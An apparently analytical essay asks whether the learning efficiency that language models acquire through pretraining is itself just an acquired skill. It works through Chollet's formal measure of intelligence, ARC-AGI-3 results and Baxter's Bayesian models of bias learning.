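# Whether skill-acquisition efficiency learned from data is just another acquired skill

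## The question: skill, learning efficiency and two meanings of "just another skill"

Skill is competence at a particular task or a narrow set of tasks. Skill-acquisition efficiency, or learning efficiency, is how little new experience a system needs to become competent at an unfamiliar task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was highly skilled at chess but had almost no learning efficiency. As François Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, neither the machine nor what its engineers learned by building it carried over to anything except similar board games.

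ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, makes games that give the player a coloured grid, a few keys to press and no instructions. In its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to find out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The designers aim for games that a newcomer can finish within about twenty minutes, and most take only a few. A successful player has learned, in that time, a skill that nobody prepared them for.

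Many players fail. For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played games they had never seen, with one attempt at each. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. The ability is also not unique to people. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, note that language models now reach the ceiling on the public games when engineers give them a good harness, meaning software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

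Chollet proposed using the word "intelligence" for learning efficiency, measured over a range of tasks and adjusted for the system's prior knowledge, its amount of practice and how hard the tasks were to generalise to. He did so because engineers can make a system skilled by giving it enough prior knowledge or practice. One of his examples is a lookup table that stores an enormous number of game situations, each with a good move, and answers any new situation with the move for the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table can play any video game well, but it generalises no better than it did at the start, because the rule for "nearest" never changes.

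That distinction was clear when the skilled systems were lookup tables and chess programs, but it became less clear when training on broad data began to produce systems that learn new tasks quickly.

### Networks that learn, and networks that learn to learn

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, a training program runs the network on one example after another. Each time, it compares the output with the right answer, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. Engineers usually freeze the weights after training, so they stay the same while people use the network.

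A language model is a network that learned in this way to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. When it runs, it uses its weights and its context, meaning the user's request, any other text it was given and what it has written so far. If the context includes a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, a large model will often get the next one right, even though its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 made it famous in 2020. Few-shot learning is a broader term for learning a task from a few examples by any means.

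Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. A slow process, the outer learner, shapes the system across these tasks and produces a fast process, the inner learner, which learns a single new task. In a language model, the outer learner is the training run and the inner learner is whatever the frozen network does with its context. In a person, the outer learner is some mixture of evolution and upbringing, in disputed proportions.

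Experience is the relevant new information a learner receives about a task while learning it. A prior is what the learner already contains before the task begins that makes some solutions easier to reach than others. Both are relative to a task, which matters here because the outer learner's experience becomes the inner learner's prior.

The people playing the unknown games had priors too. Liu and colleagues recorded players thinking aloud, and in 37 of 144 successful runs the player drew an analogy to something outside the game. One player took an object for a teleport pipe from *Super Mario*, tried it, and dropped the idea when the game did not respond that way. In a 2018 experiment described in the post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Dubey and colleagues tested the effect of such priors by hiding familiar cues in a simple platform game. For instance, they drew meaningful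 objects as plain blocks and filled the background with textures that hid the ladders. When the main object cues were masked together, the time people needed rose from under two minutes to over twenty.

### The collapse argument

If practice on earlier tasks can supply the ability to learn later ones, it is tempting to conclude that learning ability was a skill all along. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

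1. Intelligence is learning efficiency.
2. Training on sufficiently broad data produces learning efficiency.
3. Whatever training produces is an acquired skill.
4. So intelligence is an acquired skill.
5. So two systems never differ in intelligence as something separate from what they have picked up. They differ only in the priors they bring to the next task.

Step 1 is a definition, and one can reject it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, quotes an older version from H. Woodrow, "the capacity to acquire capacity", and objects that children learn better than adults, so this definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chen also points out that learning curves cross. One student quickly reaches 90% of mastery and then slows down, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first near the end. The crossing curves seem to me the more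 serious problem, because nobody can rank two learners without first choosing a target level of competence. But this is a reason to measure carefully, and it doesn't support the distinction between skill and learning efficiency. Anyone who rejects step 1 outright has no such distinction left to dispute.

In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on step 2 in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel claimed that pre-training on ever larger scales itself builds the capacity to generalise efficiently. His example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after receiving a grammar book and a dictionary of that language in its context. Chollet answered that "generality is not specificity scaled up", because the space of possible skills is infinite and learning more of them brings a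 model no closer to being able to master an arbitrary one. But when asked why bigger models need fewer examples, he gave a reply that concedes most of step 2. He said that they have more reusable building blocks, which help to the extent that the new material resembles what the models have learned before. Models have since done much that Chollet then thought was out of their reach, so step 2 is more plausible now than it was at the time of the interview.

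*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* contains an argument close to step 5, under the heading "All about the priors". On this view, the ability to learn from few examples depends largely on the representations a learner starts with. The same network learns very inefficiently from random weights and very quickly from a good base. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has had nearly two decades of preparation. An efficiency figure therefore means little unless the priors are stated.

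Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that if preparation were all that mattered, somebody could give a known learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of roaming, watching and reading, add thirty hours at the wheel, and get a competent driver. Nobody has done this, and Byrnes takes that to mean that no existing algorithm can. The person who replied put the chance at about 60% that a much larger version of a known game-learning algorithm could learn to drive as well as a human from roughly two years of varied driving, but conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. If those ideas concern how a system turns experience into priors, then two systems with the same history can still end up unequal, and the "only" in step 5 is too strong.

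### Where the argument slips

Step 3 is the weak point, because whether it is true depends on what "skill" means. In the loose sense, a skill is anything that training produces. Step 3 is then true by definition, and step 4 means only that the efficiency was acquired in the way skills are. This is the origin reading.

In the strict sense, a skill is competence at a narrow set of tasks. Step 4 then makes a much more interesting claim, that the acquired efficiency has limited reach, as skills do. Reach here means how far from its training tasks a learning ability still works. This can be called the reach reading. But step 3 is then no longer true by definition. It becomes the empirical claim that training only ever produces narrow abilities, and nothing in the argument supports that claim.

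So the origin reading does not entail the reach reading. For example, a child learns both the times tables up to twelve and the procedure for long multiplication from a finite number of examples. The procedure works on numbers that nobody has ever written down, while the tables stop at twelve times twelve.

In machines too, training might leave behind a stock of particular cases or a general method. A Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, illustrates the difference. Chollet said in 2024 that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine. Current models may differ. Patel brought up grokking, in which a network learning a kind of arithmetic first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training on the same data, follows a rule that gets unseen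 sums right. Chollet did not dispute this. He suggested that under continued pressure towards shorter solutions, the network replaces the memorised list with a compact program, and that compact programs generalise best.

Addition is one task, and a method for learning tasks is harder to learn. The reach reading may still be true of every learned learner, but it needs its own argument. The discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains one in terms of Bayesian inference, the mathematics of revising beliefs on evidence. A learner that weighs hypotheses against evidence can do no better than its hypotheses allow. If training fixed those hypotheses and the truth about some new task lies far outside them, more examples in the context will not help.

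I think this is correct, but it applies to every learner, people included. In Chollet's example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few dots on a page, and come close to the best possible. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules, "always go to the farthest dot". Human learning ability has limits too, which is why Chollet calls it highly specialised. The useful question about an acquired learning ability is therefore how far it extends, which has to be measured.

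### A compact core or a large repertoire

The dispute over terminology reflects two hypotheses about what general intelligence is made of. Under the compact-core hypothesis, it rests on a small mechanism that, once present, works across all domains, using knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or law as material. Under the repertoire hypothesis, general intelligence is a collection of separately learned skills and pieces of knowledge that looks general because it is so large, and a core mechanism either doesn't exist or contributes little.

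Whether the compact core or the repertoire is the right view matters for AI risk because progress would look different under each. With a compact core, one improvement to it would raise every ability at once, including abilities that nobody trained for or thought to test. AI systems that do AI research might find such an improvement, and a system could then quickly go from harmless to dangerous in many domains. With a repertoire, abilities would grow domain by domain, because each domain needs its own practice and data, some of which only the outside world can supply. A system that excelled at AI research would still have to learn how to run a factory or a political campaign. Outsiders would have more warning and more places to intervene, although a repertoire can include dangerous skills too.

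The origin reading leaves open whether a system has a compact core or a repertoire, since training could produce either. If the reach reading is true, every learning ability that comes out of training works only on tasks close to the ones that produced it, and the systems now in use, however impressive, are repertoires.

### Four questions for any learner

We need to know four things about a learner, whether a monkey, a person or a language model, to tell which reading fits it.

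1. **What was the outer learner, and what experience did it consume?** The amounts differ wildly. By the estimate in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person meets about 200 million tokens of language on the way to adulthood, and a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. The usual defence of the models is that evolution did our pre-training. Against this, the essay points to the size of the human genome, about three gigabytes, when a frontier model's weights fill terabytes; evolution more plausibly supplied the settings and goals for learning than the learned content. Others want to count everything a child sees, hears and touches, which narrows the gap enormously. But blind and deafblind people, who miss most of that stream, are no less intelligent for it, and that makes the raw sensory count a doubtful measure of relevant experience.

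2. **What does the inner learner do?** It might find a stored solution and fill in new values, or it might put together a solution that it did not have. Success alone does not tell these apart. Patel took Gemini's translations as the learning of a new language, and Chollet assumed that the model had a suitable template from its vast training data and reused it. To decide, one has to look at the process, either by opening up the network or by choosing tasks on which the two would give different answers.

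3. **How far does it reach?** The test tasks have to differ from the training tasks in known ways, which is easy to arrange for a small network in a laboratory and hard for a model that has read most of the internet. Reach also comes in degrees. The players in the experiment with hidden cues still learned the game; it cost them more than ten times as long.

4. **How large is it, and did it appear suddenly?** Size here means description length, the length of the shortest program that would produce the thing. A short description and a sudden arrival would both suit a compact core, and a mechanism that grows a little with every added task looks like a repertoire. Patel gave a reason to expect something compact, which Chollet accepted: for a network with limited room, one program that performs many skills is cheaper to store than many programs that perform one each. Suddenness is the weaker sign,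 because a test with a pass mark can jump from failure to success while the ability underneath improves smoothly.

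## Chollet's definition of intelligence and where it places learned learning ability

Chollet published his definition in 2019, a year before GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known. He had in mind systems that learned one task at a time, where the learner is easy to distinguish from the skill it acquires. That distinction is harder to make for a pretrained language model. Step 1 of the collapse argument uses Chollet's definition, so how much of the argument holds depends on the details of that definition.

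### How to buy a skill

Chollet objects that an engineer can "buy" any amount of skill with either priors or data. Using priors means building the answers into the system. An engineer who works out how to solve one type of IQ question can write a program that answers such questions perfectly, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper of a written proof.

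Skill gained from data is a less obvious case, because the machine does learn something. The lookup table gets better at its game with every situation it stores, but its rule for finding the "nearest" one stays as an engineer wrote it. Chollet therefore treats the power to generalise as separate from both priors and data. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win.

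In people, skill is decent evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for many other things. A machine can become skilled without such abilities, and in that case we can't infer intelligence from its skill.

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep networks were much like the lookup table, though he allowed that measurement might show later methods generalising more strongly. The collapse argument starts from that possibility. Pretraining on broad data seems both to add entries and to change the rule for which entry counts as nearest, since a network that has seen many tasks groups new situations differently from an untrained one. The lookup table example doesn't settle what to say about a system whose rule improves, because the table's rule can't.

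### The formula

In Chollet's formal definition, an intelligent system practises a task and then writes a *skill program*, a fixed program for doing that task. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that wrote it. For example, a training algorithm for games is an intelligent system, and the chess network it outputs is a skill program.

Chollet measures the ingredients in description length. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If y contains most of x, H(x | y) is small. For a given task, Sol is the shortest program that performs well enough to pass.

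The priors, P, are the share of that solution which the system already contains before it practises:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS)}{H(Sol)}$$

IS is the whole system at the start, including how it learns. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and the shortest program that can produce it by reading the system is 200 bits, then P = 0.8. Only relevant information counts, so knowing the capitals of Europe barely raises a system's P for chess.

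Experience, E, is the relevant information that the system receives during practice and did not already have:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \left[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \right]$$

Here IS_t is the system at step t, and data_t consists of the situation, the system's response and the feedback at that step. The bracket measures how much the new data shortens the part of the solution that was still missing. Because Chollet adds this up over the steps, information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when it reappears. In his example of a 100-step course, a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten steps, so only those add to its E, while a slow learner that needs all 100 steps has all 100 counted.

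The last ingredient is generalization difficulty, GD. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during practice. Then

$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS)}{H(Sol)}$$

which is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the simplest program that fits the practice. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. In practice the learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and one of the shortest programs that fits is "true if above zero". Then −0.1 turns out to be "true" as well. The short program gets it wrong, while a longer one that stores both points and copies the label of the closer one gets it right.

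The intelligence of a system is then

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_C p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

T is a task, and Avg is the average over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. θ is the passing level of skill on the task, and ω is the value we place on passing, which is zero for tasks nobody cares about. C is a curriculum, one possible course of practice that ends with the system passing, and p is the probability of that curriculum. A system that passes only half the time therefore loses half the credit. The remaining term for each task, GD divided by the sum of P and E, measures how much the system had to go beyond its practice per unit of information it had about the solution.

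Fixing the skill threshold θ in advance makes it possible to compare systems whose learning curves cross, but someone has to choose the threshold. Chollet adds that a comparison is fair only over tasks that both systems can learn.

The definitions also imply that GD can't exceed 1 − P, give or take a small constant. A program that can read both IS and TrainSol can ignore TrainSol, so it never needs more bits than one that can read only IS. Priors therefore lower the score by both reducing the numerator and increasing the denominator.

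Oddly, the formula gives almost no credit to a child who learns long multiplication from a large practice set. A list of the answers would be longer than the general procedure, so the shortest program that fits the practice is the procedure itself, and generalisation difficulty (GD) is close to zero. The same goes for a network that first memorises its sums and later finds the rule. Chollet accepts this kind of result because, he argues, such tasks involve no real uncertainty. But finding the shortest program is hard, and the formula compares programs without counting the work of finding them.

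### Two kinds of prior

P combines everything a system starts with into one number, but in his prose Chollet distinguishes between kinds of human prior. He leaves reflexes aside as too closely tied to the human body and describes two other kinds. *Knowledge priors* are assumptions about things around us, for instance that the world contains objects. *Meta-learning priors* govern how we learn, and may include the assumption that information comes in modules built from smaller modules.

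Chollet wants testers to control for knowledge priors but not for meta-learning priors, which are the strategies by which a brain turns experience into knowledge. Controlling for these strategies would make no sense because they are what the tester is trying to measure, and Chollet writes that "they *are* intelligence".

For the knowledge priors he relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke. It lists four systems of assumptions that humans start with:

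- Objects hold together, continue to exist and act on each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

Chollet thinks evolution could not have given humans vastly more innate knowledge than a few basic assumptions about objects, agents, number and geometry, because it passes information into the genome very slowly and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. A test that relies only on these assumptions, and avoids words, arrows and pictures of cats, gives people and machines roughly the same start. Machines that begin with more knowledge of the test tasks than these assumptions provide should not take it.

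The collapse argument starts from footnote 7, where Chollet grants that the line between meta-learning priors and knowledge priors is "subjective since knowledge facilitates skill acquisition". His example is the brain machinery for finding our way around in two dimensions. One can call it knowledge about space or a specialised way of learning about places, and nothing about the machinery determines which description is correct.

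The same is true of most of what a network acquires in pretraining. Someone who counts all of it as knowledge will subtract it and find little intelligence in the model, while someone who counts it as learning ability will keep it and may find a great deal. If both choices are legitimate, then a difference in intelligence between two systems is just a difference in priors, which is step 5. Chollet's own account of where learning ability comes from makes this conclusion harder to reject. He holds that human generalisation comes from priors, since by the No Free Lunch theorem no learner beats chance when averaged over every possible problem.

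Although the line is blurred, some cases are easy to classify. A memorised answer to one puzzle is clearly knowledge. A habit of changing one thing at a time and watching what happens is a way of learning, and it helps even with puzzles the learner knows nothing about. But the footnote leaves no principled way to sort the many cases in between, which include concepts such as symmetry and containment. These are facts about pictures, but they also help a learner choose which hypotheses to try first.

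### One model, scored twice

The formula offers a way around the sorting problem because it needs only P, E and GD, but all three depend on when we start measuring. Suppose a pretrained language model learns a new puzzle from a few demonstrations. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, with the skill level and the task's value both set to 1 and a curriculum that always succeeds.

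| Clock starts | P | E | GD at most | Score at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Before pretraining | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 |

If measurement starts after pretraining, the weights are part of the starting system. They already hold 80% of the solution, as concepts that the puzzle combines, so P is 0.8. The demonstrations supply another 10%, so E is 0.1. P and E needn't add up to 1, because the model may pass with a program other than the shortest. GD can't exceed 1 − 0.8, so the score is at most 0.2 / 0.9.

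If measurement starts before pretraining, the starting system is a network with random weights, which contains no information about the puzzle. All the text it read then counts as practice. Ideas such as counting and symmetry appear repeatedly in that text, and the network absorbs only a little each time, so the formula counts much of the same information again at every appearance. An E of 50 means that the network received fifty times as much relevant information as the solution contains, so the score is at most 1/50. That is at most a tenth of the other bound, for the same model giving the same answer.

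The lower score stretches Chollet's definition. For simplicity, he resets the system to a blank state, with only its built-in priors, before each new task, and he did not design E for years of reading that was nearly all unrelated to the task. He says the setup extends readily to lifelong learning but doesn't work out that extension, which would have to specify how to divide one stream of experience among many tasks.

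In Chollet's vocabulary too, whether in-context learning counts as skill or intelligence depends on how broadly one defines a task. If the task is "continue any text", the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the frozen network is its skill program, which Chollet says can include the ability to adapt to new situations within the task. If the task is a single puzzle, the frozen network is the intelligent system and the skill program is whatever it infers from the demonstrations.

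Others have noticed that the starting point needs to be stated. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of skill acquisition on Chollet's puzzles, uses "skill acquisition" to mean inference from the demonstrations within one puzzle and explicitly excludes longer training. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes the starting point part of his definitions. His "acquisition depth" is the least work needed to get from a specified earlier condition to a system with a required capability, given only a near-minimal description of the goal. The same result can take enormous work from one starting condition and little from another that inherits the products of earlier work. He also requires the evaluator to specify what counts as part of the system, because a language model's weights alone and the same model inside a program that checks its answers are different systems.

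*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) also measures the effect of the starting point. The researchers trained models while withholding the answers for one skill, such as judging king safety in chess. They then restored the answers and counted how many tokens each model needed to reach a fixed level. In chess, a model whose general training had reached the point at which an ordinary model has the skill needed 30% as many tokens as a model of the same size starting from random weights. The figures were 24% for web text and 38% for SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters. Part of the saving may come from existing skill, since the chess models already scored between 0.32 and 0.50 on king safety before the answers were restored.

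The same difficulty arises with humans. In 2019 Chollet described Core Knowledge as innate, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that children acquire these priors very early, typically before the age of four. On that description, E leaves out roughly the first four years of a person's experience. A fair comparison would need to start counting a language model's experience at an equivalent point, and it is unclear what that point would be.

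### Knowing the answer and knowing how to learn

A defender of Chollet can reply that the formula does not need the two kinds of prior. Whatever a system knows about a solution is counted in P, and its ability to use data is reflected in E, so the knowledge and the ability stay distinct however the system acquired them.

To test this, suppose two networks face a puzzle unlike anything they have seen before, so that P = 0.1 for both. One has pretrained on other puzzles, needs to see each clue only once, and passes with E = 0.9. The other has not, needs to see each clue several times, and passes with E = 5. GD is at most 0.9 for each, so their scores are at most 0.9 and about 0.18. Here pretraining made a fivefold difference without giving the network any more information about the solution.

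So the reply is right about the mathematics, and it weakens the collapse argument. If we count experience only after pretraining, a learning ability that came entirely from data counts as intelligence in Chollet's sense. Its origin doesn't make it a skill. It would be a skill if P were high on every puzzle the network could pass, so that the network was always mostly recalling. That is the reach reading, which in the formula is a claim about the size of P.

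Nobody can calculate the numbers in Chollet's definition. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no program can compute description length, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. A file compressor gives an upper limit, but a much shorter program may exist. So when a model solves an unfamiliar puzzle, we can't calculate whether its weights already held most of the solution or whether it learned quickly. Chollet concedes that it would be impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full, and advises testers to compare only systems with similar priors. People and language models don't have similar priors, so his advice rules out comparing them, which is the comparison that most interests people.

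Gurevich's other technical objection is that GD depends on the programming language used to measure length. Theorists usually ignore this dependence because switching languages changes any description length by at most a constant. But GD is a ratio, and adding a constant to both the numerator and the denominator can change it greatly. If the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 100, GD is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million symbols longer, GD is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1.

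The whole score changes even more. Suppose P and E are both 0.5 in the original language, so that the score is 0.01. P and E are each a difference in length divided by the length of the solution. The extra million cancels out of the difference but stays in the divisor, so each falls to about 0.00005. The score rises to about 10,000, although the system hasn't changed. Gurevich accepts that people could, at least in principle, agree on a language with as little built in as possible. That would remove the absurd cases, but the choice of language would still matter for short solutions, like those of simple puzzles.

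Description length also leaves out running time. Sunehag's example is a chess endgame with few pieces. The rules of chess and of optimal play fit in a short program and determine whether each position is won, lost or drawn, but working out the full table takes a huge amount of computing. By the same reasoning, the shortest program for perfect chess is an exhaustive search that would never finish in practice, and a system that knows only the rules already contains most of that program. A player who can find a good move in a minute has an ability that P and E don't measure. Chollet knowingly left out computing time, energy and risk. He lists them as kinds of efficiency that others could add, and chose information because he thought it the most useful for research at the time.

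Gurevich likes Chollet's verbal definition but finds the formalization unconvincing. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it, and he thinks description length can serve as inspiration but not as a foundation. His criticism seems fair if the formula is meant to measure intelligence, but the formula is still useful for keeping track of what a claim about intelligence has to specify.

Gurevich also presented the definition to Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner who has proposed a rival notion called educability. Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. For people, one answer could be the quick learning that IQ tests partly measure. For pretrained networks, the answer again depends on the starting point. The model describes how fast the network learns new things if we start from the finished network, or how inefficiently it was trained if we start before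 pretraining.

### The definition since 2024

In his 2024 conversation with Patel, Chollet still distinguished sharply between skill and intelligence. In a later talk, reported by the AI news site The Decoder, he compared skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. The comparison doesn't answer the collapse argument, because building roads is itself a skill that people learn.

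In the abstract of *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) writes that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" and calls for tests of how efficiently systems acquire skills. In a remark from the same year, quoted by Willison (2025), he accepted that some machines have something other than "pure memorized skill". He wrote that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1, the set of puzzles he published with the definition, shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", but that passing tells us little about how intelligent the system is.

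By January 2026 Chollet had changed his objection. He and his colleagues argue that the reasoning of AI systems depends on how well their knowledge covers a domain, while human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way, and they call for new methods to separate reasoning from knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with footnote 7, which says that no sharp boundary exists. It also overstates how independent human reasoning is from knowledge, since people slowed down drastically in a platform game once Dubey's team hid the familiar cues. People probably depend less on knowledge of a particular domain than current models do, but the difference is one of degree.

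The practical versions of the definition use rules to set the starting point. On its *ARC-AGI Series* web page, ARC Prize calls a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it "can match the learning efficiency of humans". In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize measures that efficiency by counting the actions a player takes from first contact with a game. Reading, thinking and everything before the game don't count. The official ranking excludes software written specially for these games and systems trained on similar ones, but allows any amount of general pretraining. In terms of Chollet's two kinds of prior, preparation aimed at the test counts as skill supplied in advance, and all other preparation counts as part of the system being tested.

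The designers also found a usable stand-in for description length. They judged two games too alike if they could find a single program that solves both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This roughly measures how much information one solution contains about another, though the result depends on how good the designers are at finding short programs.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, raises the objection that a measure built around one class of puzzle may capture only aptitude for that class. That question became pressing in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels when its software preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from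 machines, and acknowledges that by its own measure the model has passed human parity. It still does not call the model AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and preset goals. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and the games sample only a small part of that range.

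## An ideal learner whose prior comes from earlier tasks

The quantities in Chollet's formula can't be calculated for real learners, but they are easy to calculate for an idealised learner that has to pick the right rule from a fixed list. This case also favours the collapse argument, because ideal learners that see the same examples can differ in learning efficiency only if their priors differ.

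### Counting the examples

The ideal learner revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis. When evidence arrives, it multiplies each probability by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence, then rescales them to add up to one. Hypotheses that predicted the evidence gain probability, and those that ruled it out drop to zero.

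Suppose the task is to find out which of 1,024 possible rules is in force, and each example answers a yes/no question about it. An example gives the learner one bit of information if the learner thought both answers equally likely beforehand. Whatever the answer is, it eliminates rules that held half of the total probability, and rescaling then doubles the probability of every survivor. The true rule always survives, so its probability doubles with each example until it reaches one. The number of doublings is

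$$\text{examples needed} \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{prior}(h)}$$

where h is the true rule. A learner with no relevant background gives each rule a prior of 1/1,024. It takes ten doublings to get from there to one, so this learner needs ten examples whichever rule is true.

A second learner has done many such tasks before. In nine out of ten of them, the true rule was one of the same eight, so the learner's prior divides 90% of the probability among those eight rules and 10% among the other 1,016. Each of the eight starts at about 1 in 9 and takes about three examples to learn, while each of the others starts at about 1 in 10,000 and takes about 13. The learner needs the equivalent of three of those 13 examples to overcome its expectation that the rule is one of the eight, and the other ten to find the right rule among the 1,016.

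| Examples needed | Even prior | Learned prior | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a favoured rule | 10 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| For any other rule | 10 | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| Average on tasks like the earlier ones | 10 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Average if all rules become equally likely | 10 | 13.2 | 10.8 |

The first two learners reason the same way from the same examples, but the second is more than twice as fast on familiar tasks, only because of its history. Step 5 of the collapse argument, that learners differ only in the priors they bring, is therefore true of ideal learners.

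In this example, the learned prior speeds up learning of the rules it favours but slows learning of the others, because probabilities must add up to one. If all 1,024 rules become equally likely, no prior can bring the average below ten, and the learned prior raises it to 13.2.

But the slowdown on unfamiliar tasks can be small. The last column of the table shows a cautious learner that gives half its probability to the learned prior and spreads the other half evenly. It is almost as fast on familiar tasks, and on the rest it never needs more than one example beyond the beginner's ten. The slowdown is unlimited only if the learner gives some rule a probability of exactly zero, because doubling zero gives zero and no number of examples can lead it to that rule.

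### How tasks teach a prior

The second learner had somehow acquired a prior that fitted its tasks. Jonathan Baxter worked out what it takes to acquire one. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2019), a paper from the 1990s that went online much later, uses the example of a neural network that learns to recognise faces. Some settings of its weights recognise Jon, others recognise Mary or detect smiles, and most compute nothing useful. If the learner knew which settings were face recognisers, one photograph of Jon would rule out nearly all the settings that recognise other people. A few more, with Jon smiling, frowning and bearded, would rule out the settings that only detect smiles or beards. With the vague priors that engineers usually choose, it would need thousands of photographs.

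To learn the better prior, the learner applies Bayes' rule one level up. It starts with many candidate priors and a probability for each, and every task it meets is evidence for the candidates that made such a task likely. This is hierarchical Bayesian inference. Baxter shows that for a learner facing n related tasks, the information needed per task approaches

$$a + b\,\frac{\log n}{n}$$

as n grows. Here a is what a task would cost if the learner knew the true prior from the start, and b is half the number of adjustable quantities in the prior. Suppose that a thousand weights encode what all faces have in common, so that b is 500. Averaged over 1,000 tasks, the learner's ignorance of the prior costs it about five bits per task, and averaged over 100,000 tasks, less than a tenth of a bit. The cost a remains however many tasks there are, because even an expert on faces has to find out which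 one is Jon's.

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, reaches a similar conclusion without Bayesian assumptions. Its learner chooses a set of hypotheses to search, and the number of examples it needs per task falls roughly as a + b/n. The paper also mentions an experiment that bears on Chollet's lookup table, whose rule for the "nearest" stored case never changes. Baxter and a colleague trained such a rule, a measure of distance between images, on 400 Japanese characters, then kept it fixed and used it successfully to learn 2,600 other characters. So a system can learn the rule for "nearest", and learning it on some tasks can make others easier, although all the tasks in this experiment were Japanese characters.

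The theory has the same limit, because its guarantees cover only new tasks from the same "environment", meaning tasks drawn with the same probabilities as the old ones. Even then, the guarantees hold only on average, and Baxter points out that a learned bias may still do very badly on particular tasks.

Data alone can't supply the prior either, since somebody has to provide the candidates. Baxter calls the choice of candidates the learner's "hyper-bias". The learner has nothing to narrow down if the only candidate is the set of all possible functions, and no number of tasks will help if none of the candidates suits the environment. Baxter argues that a good hyper-bias is often much easier to find than a good bias. An engineer who has no idea which features distinguish faces can still guess that some small set does, and provide a network large enough to find them.

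These models describe what a learner could achieve, but not how it would get there. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) links them to MAML, a method that engineers use. MAML trains a network on many tasks to find starting weights from which a little further training is enough to learn a new task. The paper shows that this amounts to inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the starting weights act as the prior and the further training revises it. For this kind of meta-learning at least, "the system learned how to learn" and "the system learned a prior" describe the same process, much as the collapse argument claims.

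### Why one prior can serve many tasks

If every prior favours some tasks over others, it seems that no learner could be better than another in general. This is the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet relied on. In the version David Wolpert proved in 1996, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right, averaged over every possible way of labelling examples "yes" or "no".

There are also 1,024 ways to label ten objects "yes" or "no", which makes the theorem easy to check in a small case. If all the labellings are equally likely, seeing nine labels tells a learner nothing about the tenth, because the two labellings that remain are equally likely too. A learner with an even prior therefore needs to see all ten examples and never generalises, so any learner that does generalise must have an uneven prior.

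But the theorem averages over tasks that hardly ever occur. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that almost all possible labellings are random noise, with no description much shorter than the full list of labels. Real data have structure that a short program can capture, and data from unrelated fields share much of it. A learner that favours short descriptions will do badly mainly on noise, which no learner can learn. In the table, the average of 13.2 matters only if the 1,016 neglected rules occur.

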